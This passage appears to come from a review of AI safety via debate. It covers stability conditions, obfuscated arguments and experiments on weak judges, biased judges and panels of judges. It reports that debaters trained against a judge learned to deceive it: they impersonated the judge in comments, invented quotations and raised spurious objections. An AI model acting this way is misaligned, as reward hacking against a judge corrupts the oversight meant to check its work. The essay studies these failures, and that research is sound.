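A small example shows how this removes the benefit of obfuscation. Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the first a 9/10 probability of being true. If it is true, the false one must be among the other nine, so he gives the second 8/9, and so on down to 0 for the tenth. The product of these probabilities is 0, which matches his belief that the main claim is false.

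Alice then picks the first subclaim and says that 9/10 is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim turns out to be true, and she gains in proportion to Bob's error of 0.1. Once in ten it is false, and she loses in proportion to 0.9. Her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" wouldn't help Alice either. Real arguments are less tidy, but Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth, without far more computing power than she has.

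An outsider would learn very little from one of these debates. In nine out of ten, the last subclaim is true even though the main claim is false, and the transcript contains no refutation to check. The judge is protected because, over many debates, Alice gains nothing by lying, so training gives her no reason to do it.

An honest Alice also needs a way to win when Bob lies. Suppose he gives her true claim a low probability. He must eventually either give honest estimates, which will contradict his earlier one, or face the judge's decision in the last round. Because the stakes keep rising, Alice's gain at that point outweighs all her earlier losses.

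For this to work, Alice's argument has to be stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. Suppose a true claim requires 100 subclaims to all be true. If Bob assigns each subclaim a probability of 99%, the whole claim's probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. He has cast serious doubt on a true claim while being only one percentage point off on each subclaim, which leaves Alice almost no error to point out.

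Independent evidence can make an argument stable. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time, so the conclusion is less likely to be wrong than any single source. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable version of an argument exists whenever each judgment it relies on has enough independent support. But the judge needs some reason to believe that the sources are independent.

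The guarantee therefore applies to well-trained debaters, averaged over many questions. If Alice has stable arguments built from subclaims she knows to be true or false, and training reaches equilibrium, she does best by telling the truth. If she has no stable argument, she still gains nothing by lying, but she may not be able to win by telling the truth either.

### True claims without stable arguments

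Soon after the proposal appeared, Barnes commented that she found the mathematics impressive but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can keep liars from winning by dismissing every argument that might be obfuscated, but then an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile also loses.

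The stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct, as most mathematical proofs do. Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples she had started from. She saw two ways forward: obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even in a long proof, but the stability condition does not account for this.

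Brown-Cohen and Irving concede much of this. They say they have found one route to stability but have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In his reply to Barnes, Irving agreed and said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation at all. His colleague Jacob Pfau pressed her on why she thought the result mattered so little, since many people had not realised that obfuscation can stop true claims from winning without letting false ones win. The result is a real gain for safety, but it is less help to someone who needs a debate to establish a true and complicated answer.

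In the same discussion, Irving added the condition that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, or a very different one, she may find arguments that he cannot defend against.

Not everyone shares Irving's confidence in this line of research. In August 2026 he debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement. No theorem about equilibrium can settle their disagreement, because such a theorem doesn't establish whether anyone will manage to train models that reach an equilibrium.

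An early attempt to do so went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger commercial models as the judge. The estimator learned from the judge's rulings on whether subclaims were true, and the prover was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

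The measurements suggest that the agents hardly learned to play, although the abstract describes them as settling into degenerate strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The prover's behaviour barely changed from where it started, and it mostly lost. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator rated them all near 50%, although it had been given the passage.

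Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way these models learn, not only to the models' size. They had no run with a strong model that could separate the two explanations. Their debates were also too shallow to test obfuscation, and they do not regard the result as a refutation. Still, the result is discouraging because the estimator learned so little even with a more capable model telling it which subclaims were true, which a real overseer would not have on hard questions.

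### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a protocol that gives stronger guarantees for the same kinds of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either pick a subclaim to debate further or show that her argument depends too heavily on small errors. If he shows this, she loses at once.

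In one example, the judge will accept a claim about statistics if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of her 66 papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie.

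Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single lie would reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it at random is one in 50. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction when every step relies on fallible human judgment.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this sensitivity. In the 66-paper case, ρ is 4, which corresponds to Bob's one-in-four chance. If the papers' claims must also be broken down and the debate goes *d* levels deep, his chance of ending on a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. An exhaustive search of three levels, with 99 subclaims per claim, would have to check 970,299 final subclaims.

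In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does, and the guarantee holds only on average. Here, Bob can follow the same sampling rule against any opponent, and the guarantee applies to each individual question, so a set of these debates is better evidence about a particular answer than anything prover-estimator debate produces. A single transcript is still weak evidence, because in the example a false claim could survive 63 of 64 debates.

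The protocol doesn't answer Barnes's objection. If the true figure is 50 papers out of 99, an honest Alice with no sturdier argument will lose. Li and colleagues also prove that better rules alone cannot help, because if a protocol learns about human judgment only by asking questions, the number of questions it needs grows at least as fast as ρ^*d*. To do better, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how people's judgments are related to one another.

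### A proof from one model

Bob's job in that protocol is mostly to draw random samples, so the judge may not need him. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to do without an opponent. They object that debate relies on two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold.

In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true answer in PSPACE by responding to a series of unpredictable questions. But the classical method needs a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. Researchers have also proved that no method can work for every computation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every one of the box's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

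Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough in two special cases. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If it can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers and a dishonest prover falsifies more than that, a random check of 300 will catch at least one false answer more than 95% of the time, however many answers there are in total. In the version that resists even a prover with unlimited computing power, the prover first sends a checksum, a short summary that commits it to one set of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. It must also prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

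In the second case, the black box has a strict algebraic structure in which changing one answer forces changes in many others, so a single query can be enough to expose a lie. Programmers can convert a database into this form, but no one knows how to do the same for human judgment.

Robustness is similar to the stability that recent debate protocols require, and it excludes many of the same cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a reader who misjudges a passage, but it doesn't help if the contract has one bad clause among thousands, because a random sample will probably miss it.

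Even without an opponent, the record is not a certificate, because a later reader has to trust that the prover did not know in advance which answers the verifier would check. A prover who knew could have made those answers true and lied in the rest, and the record would look the same. A reader who still has access to the full set of answers can avoid this problem by drawing a new sample.

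## Do judges check the arguments or take them on trust?

Debate theory assumes that once a large question has been reduced to a small one, the judge will decide the small one correctly. A real judge may check the claim or may believe whichever debater seems more reliable. Both can lead to the same verdict, so researchers have read judges' reasoning and varied what judges see to tell which happened.

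### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In many of debate's early successes, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues removed this advantage by showing judges the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic could help only with checking. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The researchers could mark every answer automatically. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, who had to say whether the proposer's answer was correct.

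Accuracy can flatter a judge who agrees with everything. If 61 out of 100 proposed answers are right and the judge accepts them all, the judge is 61% accurate without having detected a single mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For each of the labels "correct" and "incorrect", it starts from

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of answers that rightly received the label, *FP* the number that wrongly received it, and *FN* the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of 0.38. A perfect judge scores 1.

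The table compares debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. A point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, according to a review of the judges' responses.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
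| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, although the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, judges mostly got better at rejecting wrong answers. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work.

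Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims rather than summarise them. The two weakest judges checked less when there was a critic. When gpt-oss-20B saw only the critic's opening statement, it did its own checking in 16% of the correct verdicts reviewed.

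In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure. In the success, a programming problem asked for a tree (a branching structure) of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, made a table of checks and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the correct minimum and supplied an input on which the program would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

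In the case where the judge failed, gpt-oss-20B was judging a program that gave the wrong result when *n* was 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge produced a table showing that the program handled this case separately, which the code did not do, and confidently dismissed the objection. Anyone who read the table without the code would have thought the judge had checked the program.

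Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) revised *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June and became more sceptical, even of the successful judges. Qwen3.5-35B had done its own checking in nearly all the correct verdicts reviewed. But its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that judges were "likely just rubber stamping" a better classifier's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

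Rebuttals added nothing measurable in these experiments. In the three successful pairings, judges who read the full debate agreed with judges who read only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement on 94–99% of verdicts. These results give an outsider little reason to trust an answer more for having survived several rounds of attack.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can suggest an explanation. Since the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment also can't show how much each one matters.

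The June version adds mathematics, bringing the total to eight combinations of task and pairing, and debate beat consultancy in five of them. In one of the new wins, on mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution with no further argument. This win is weaker than it looks, because it came from the consultant's speeches lowering the judge's score.

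A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate just because debate leads judges to accept and reject answers in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random guessing would score at each format's acceptance rate. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing on code, the random-guessing scores differed by only about one point between formats, while the actual scores differed by 14. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

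### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often have beliefs about the subject before a debate begins. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements. In each condition, about half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

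The study collected judgments from 507 people across five conditions. In the ordinary debate condition, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, so more than two in five were still wrong. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after), although it made people more confident. The debate group started well below the consultancy group, so the final difference of nine points is probably a better measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point rise.

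Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Because that figure is close to the result for the debated claim, Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the correction carries over, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

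The researchers also instructed model judges to start from a true or false belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so these figures may partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

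### Panels of judges

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues combined the human judgments they had already collected into group votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

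Panels of copies of one model did worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels where two of the three had started with the right answer. When consensus was optional, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

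Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or the variety of backgrounds caused the improvement.

*SLMJury* (2026) tests how well smaller models judge whether an answer is correct when they have no debate to read. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%. If the judges had made mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 97% of the time, but the best judges mostly made the same mistakes. When judges debated one another, no group beat its strongest member.

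Mistakes that judges share are particularly dangerous if debaters learn to look for them. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The experiments with panels support using a diverse jury, but they don't test whether debaters would exploit shared mistakes, because the debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for the false claim that judges were most likely to accept.

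### When the presentation changes

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a debater presents a case can change the verdict. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote only one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical arguments. The rewritten speeches were sometimes those accusing the culprit and sometimes those accusing the innocent suspect.

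The 369 participants each read one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the evidence supports a combined effect.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the researchers selected the debates. They tried each rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The result therefore shows that some debates that sway models also sway people, but it doesn't show how far an average change of style would move people. Training a model to win would select in a similar way, by keeping whatever had worked on its judge.

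Only 30% of participants who read a rewritten debate could identify the altered side, even when asked directly after their verdict. Of those who could, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But two stories always put the true accusation first and the other two always put it second, so a difference in difficulty between the stories could produce the same gap.

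Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Attention to physical evidence may have made them better judges, or they may have focused on it in the cases where it was clearest. The study didn't test whether telling people to look at physical evidence would help.

### Can a debater's confidence warn the judge?

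A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it writes. These probabilities, usually recorded as log-probabilities, might show that a debater is less certain than its prose suggests. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied them in *The Confident Liar*, using debates about how to score student essays. One agent argued for a score and another criticised the argument. A different model then rated each agent's reasoning for how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence, and flagged severe failures such as invented evidence.

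Higher confidence went with better ratings, but the average correlation was only 0.34 for the first agent and 0.18 for the critic, whose job was to catch mistakes. These figures are probably optimistic, because they are the strongest correlations the researchers found after trying many ways of summarising the probabilities. Given one argument with a severe failure and one without, the best confidence measure would pick out the failure about 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing.

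Despite their paper's title, Keramati and colleagues don't report whether confident debaters tend to be wrong. They planned to compare one model's confidence and another model's opinion of its reasoning with the accuracy of the final answers, but so far they have compared the two only with each other.

### What happens when debaters train against a judge

These judges faced debaters that had not trained against them. Training is a harder test, because a debater rewarded by a judge can learn what the judge gets wrong. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported an early success on questions about long texts, where model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade a judge did not improve the judge's accuracy.

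Kenton and colleagues trained a larger model on competition mathematics and tracked the judge throughout. They define reward hacking as the judge's verdicts becoming less closely related to the truth during training. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

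When Bob criticised Alice's solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with an unaided judge and training with an answer key. The stability is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

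Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. They think this kind of hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. A subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, though, and Bob still quibbled over ambiguous wording under the limit. Telling him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions made no lasting difference, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

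The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Allowing Alice a rebuttal did help in this setting. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win and had less reason to invent flaws.

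Another experiment tested whether Bob could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. The researchers froze Alice's model and used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A debater can therefore identify the right answer and still have trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it.

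Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way, and their critic also learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy rose in that experiment while exploitation of the judge got worse. They also note that the Wells team's model had almost mastered its easier problems before training, and they think this led the Wells team to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

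Bob's behaviour matters less for training than for a reader of the debate, because the developers afterwards use only Alice's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts, and say that if Bob lies, the protocol has not necessarily failed. A developer can accept this if Alice's answers improve, but someone who reads the transcript later cannot treat Bob's objections as evidence.

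Alice's reasoning may also be unsound, since the judge rewards only her final answer. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The models did this even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorised. A judge who finds a bad step may still have to work out the answer independently, because the bad step doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

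### What a good record is worth

Judges' past accuracy might still justify trusting them even if they don't always check the arguments. As in the crane example, we can use a good record to estimate how likely verdicts of the same kind are to be correct, but not to tell whether a particular verdict is wrong.

It is hard to decide which verdicts are comparable. Human judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time in Carro and colleagues' study and 94% of the time in Khan and colleagues' study. The tasks and the confidence questions differed between the studies, so neither result discredits the other. But a user who has only a judge's stated confidence cannot tell which accuracy rate applies to a new question.

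The quality of the answers reaching the judge also matters. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 75% of the proposed answers are right, an accepted answer has a 93% chance of being right:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.93.$$

If the questions become harder and only 20% of the proposed answers are right, the same calculation gives 53%. An answer the judge accepts is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though the judge is no worse than before.

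A judge's track record can also go out of date as the debaters change. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs without a critic, the judge model never changed, but its verdicts became less reliable because Alice was learning to deceive it. A test of the judge before training would have overstated the reliability of its later verdicts.

If a judge gets about 300 representative questions all right, we can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 1%. Showing the same way that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions. These rates are averages across all questions, so the judge could still fail consistently on a rare type that the sample missed.

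Elasky and colleagues recommend a smaller audit before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of task. Developers would use examples with known answers to measure whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge, and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This could expose a judge like gpt-oss-20B, but it is hardest to do for tasks such as research proposals, where debate would be most useful and reliable answers are scarce.

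For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model's verdicts in place of known answers. The test would then measure how often the weaker judge agrees with the stronger model, so any mistake they share would count as a success.

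## What can be checked against something outside the debate?

Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate paper includes one experiment, in which the debaters could not fake their evidence. It used small images of handwritten digits. The debaters were two programs that could see the whole image, which was hidden from the judge. Each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels, then picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

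With six random pixels and no debate, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the right digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers let the liar use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these tests, the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the six-pixel figure dropped to 74.4%.

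Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easily mistaken for an 8. This was probably because the programs could reveal only genuine pixels from the digit itself, so the honest one could not show the judge the black gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Irving and colleagues conclude that debate works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. The possibility of a check can discourage lies even if nobody carries it out. In their cat-or-dog game for human players, Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If Bob knows she is wrong, he can win by revealing the pixel, so his silence amounts to agreement.

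Outside such games, nobody guarantees the evidence in advance. The main ways to check it are:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Match a quotation to its source | The source contains these words | Whether the source is right, and what the rest of it says |
| Test whether the source entails the claim | The claim follows from the passage, if the test is reliable | Whether the passage is true and complete |
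| Run code or tests | The program gives this output for these inputs | What it does with other inputs |
| Check a formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true, and whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Measure something or look it up | What the instrument or record shows | Whether the instrument or record is accurate |

### Quotations from a hidden text

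In later reading experiments, verified quotations served the same purpose as the genuine pixels. Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

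When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, which are not distinguishable. GPT-4 used quotations badly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates.

Khan and colleagues automated the quotation check for debates between models. When a debater marked a passage as a quotation, a program searched the story for it. The program labelled the quotation as verified if it found an exact match and as unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

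| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also tested arguments and quotations separately with model judges. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified.

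These gains depend heavily on hiding the text from the judge. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, all four judge models did better when they read the article than when they read a debate about it. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. The other two judges, the weakest one and the one as strong as the debaters, did better without debate. Much of the benefit in the earlier studies may therefore have come from showing judges parts of a text they couldn't otherwise see. Elasky and colleagues later found gains with nothing hidden, but only for judges who did some of their own checking.

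### How a true quotation can mislead

Suppose Alice supports her claim about the crane with a sentence from an inspection report: "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes." The quotation is exact, so a program that compares it with the report will approve it. But the next sentence in the report is "This assumes that contractors repair the north pier first," and the judge will learn about the pier only if Bob quotes that sentence.

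Debaters often miss such opportunities. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story in 46% of the debates that judges decided wrongly. In consultancy, where no opponent could supply the evidence, 52% of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

A debater can also draw a weak inference from a true fact. In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, each side opened with true facts chosen to favour it, so judges began with two accurate accounts that pointed to different suspects. One of the four rewriting techniques then added fallacies, such as presenting two explanations as if no others were possible, without changing the planned evidence. Checking the facts would not catch such a fallacy.

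### Whether the source supports the claim

Researchers have trained models to estimate whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Such a model can compare each claim in a debate with the passage cited for it and catch a debater who quotes accurately but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. It would not catch Alice if it were given only the sentence she quoted, because that sentence does entail her claim.

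*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that searches for papers relevant to a research hypothesis and has an advocate and a skeptic argue about what the papers show. The system cannot mark a claim as supported without attaching a 120-character passage copied from a paper's abstract. A separate entailment model then estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim.

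On 40 hypotheses, that probability averaged 0.338, almost the same as the 0.340 for a single model criticising its own work. The reported rate of hallucination, or unsupported claims, was 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Eze suggests that the entailment scores are low because the claims summarise whole abstracts and because the entailment model is too strict with scientific paraphrases. If so, the audit doesn't reliably separate good support from bad. A reader can still look up each attached passage and compare it with the claim.

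### When everyone has the same evidence

More discussion can't supply a document that none of the debaters has. *More Debate, Same Evidence*, published in August 2026, tests this by having a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether supplied evidence supported a claim. The 1,950 examples came from six datasets that included Wikipedia statements, scientific claims and answers written by AI. Depending on the dataset, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points higher to 4.4 points lower than that of a single GPT-5 mini. The panel was reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one.

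Because the panel and the single judge were different models, these figures do not isolate the effect of discussion. The panel's arguments are more informative. The typical second-round argument scored 0.068 on a measure where 0 means no new content. Where the panel gained most, it recognised 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single model, but it was no better at spotting unsupported ones. It was mainly more likely to judge any claim supported. When the researcher tried seven rewritten sets of instructions on 120 further examples, the panel got the same 49 wrong under every version, including the original.

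In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) let the debaters look for more evidence as they argued. Their system, PROClaim, holds a trial over a claim about COVID-19. Each side begins with searches for medical abstracts that support its case, and both sides see the results. In every round, each side names a gap in the evidence and searches again. New abstracts join a shared pool if they differ enough from those already there. Three judge models vote at the end.

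PROClaim was right on 81.7% of 120 claims, compared with 71.7% for a simpler debate. Without the new searches, its accuracy fell to 74.2%, while the judges agreed more often. Agreement among judges who share the same thin evidence is therefore a poor sign that they are right. The version without new searches also had a lower limit on rounds, so the searches may not explain the whole difference.

Two details weaken the case for the trial itself. A single call to GPT-5-mini, with about 19 retrieved items and no debate, scored 85.8%. And when the judges found the evidence inconclusive, Chowdhury and colleagues counted the claim as supported, by analogy with the presumption of innocence. The label "supported" alone therefore doesn't show whether the judges found good evidence for the claim or just failed to refute it.

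### Looking, measuring and running code

Sometimes the simplest check is to examine the object directly. Putting the crane on a weighbridge would show that it weighs 45 tonnes, which arguing about its papers could not establish. Anyone who doubts the result can weigh the crane again, with an accurate scale and the counterweight attached.

Debaters can make evidence easier to check by saying where they found it. The instructions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* require a web address with each piece of highlighted evidence, though someone still has to open the page and read it. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

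Running a program is also a kind of measurement. If a critic supplies an input on which the program gives the wrong answer, anyone can run the program on that input and see the failure, regardless of who found it. If people agree on the right answer, the input proves that the program is faulty. Passing tests shows only that a program works on the inputs tested.

A dishonest or careless debater can therefore mislead a judge by choosing easy tests. Elasky and colleagues examined cases in which judges had accepted faulty programs. In 35–70% of these cases, depending on the pairing of models, the judge had tried only test cases that the proposer or critic had put in the transcript. The results of those tests could all be accurate without revealing the fault.

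### What a proof checker can guarantee

A formal proof can cover every input at once. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that software can check. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the stated assumptions. The result doesn't depend on the author's honesty, the proof's length or whether an opponent read it. The checker would reject a flawed proof even if neither debater could find the flaw, so arguments in this form cannot be obfuscated in the way that worried Barnes.

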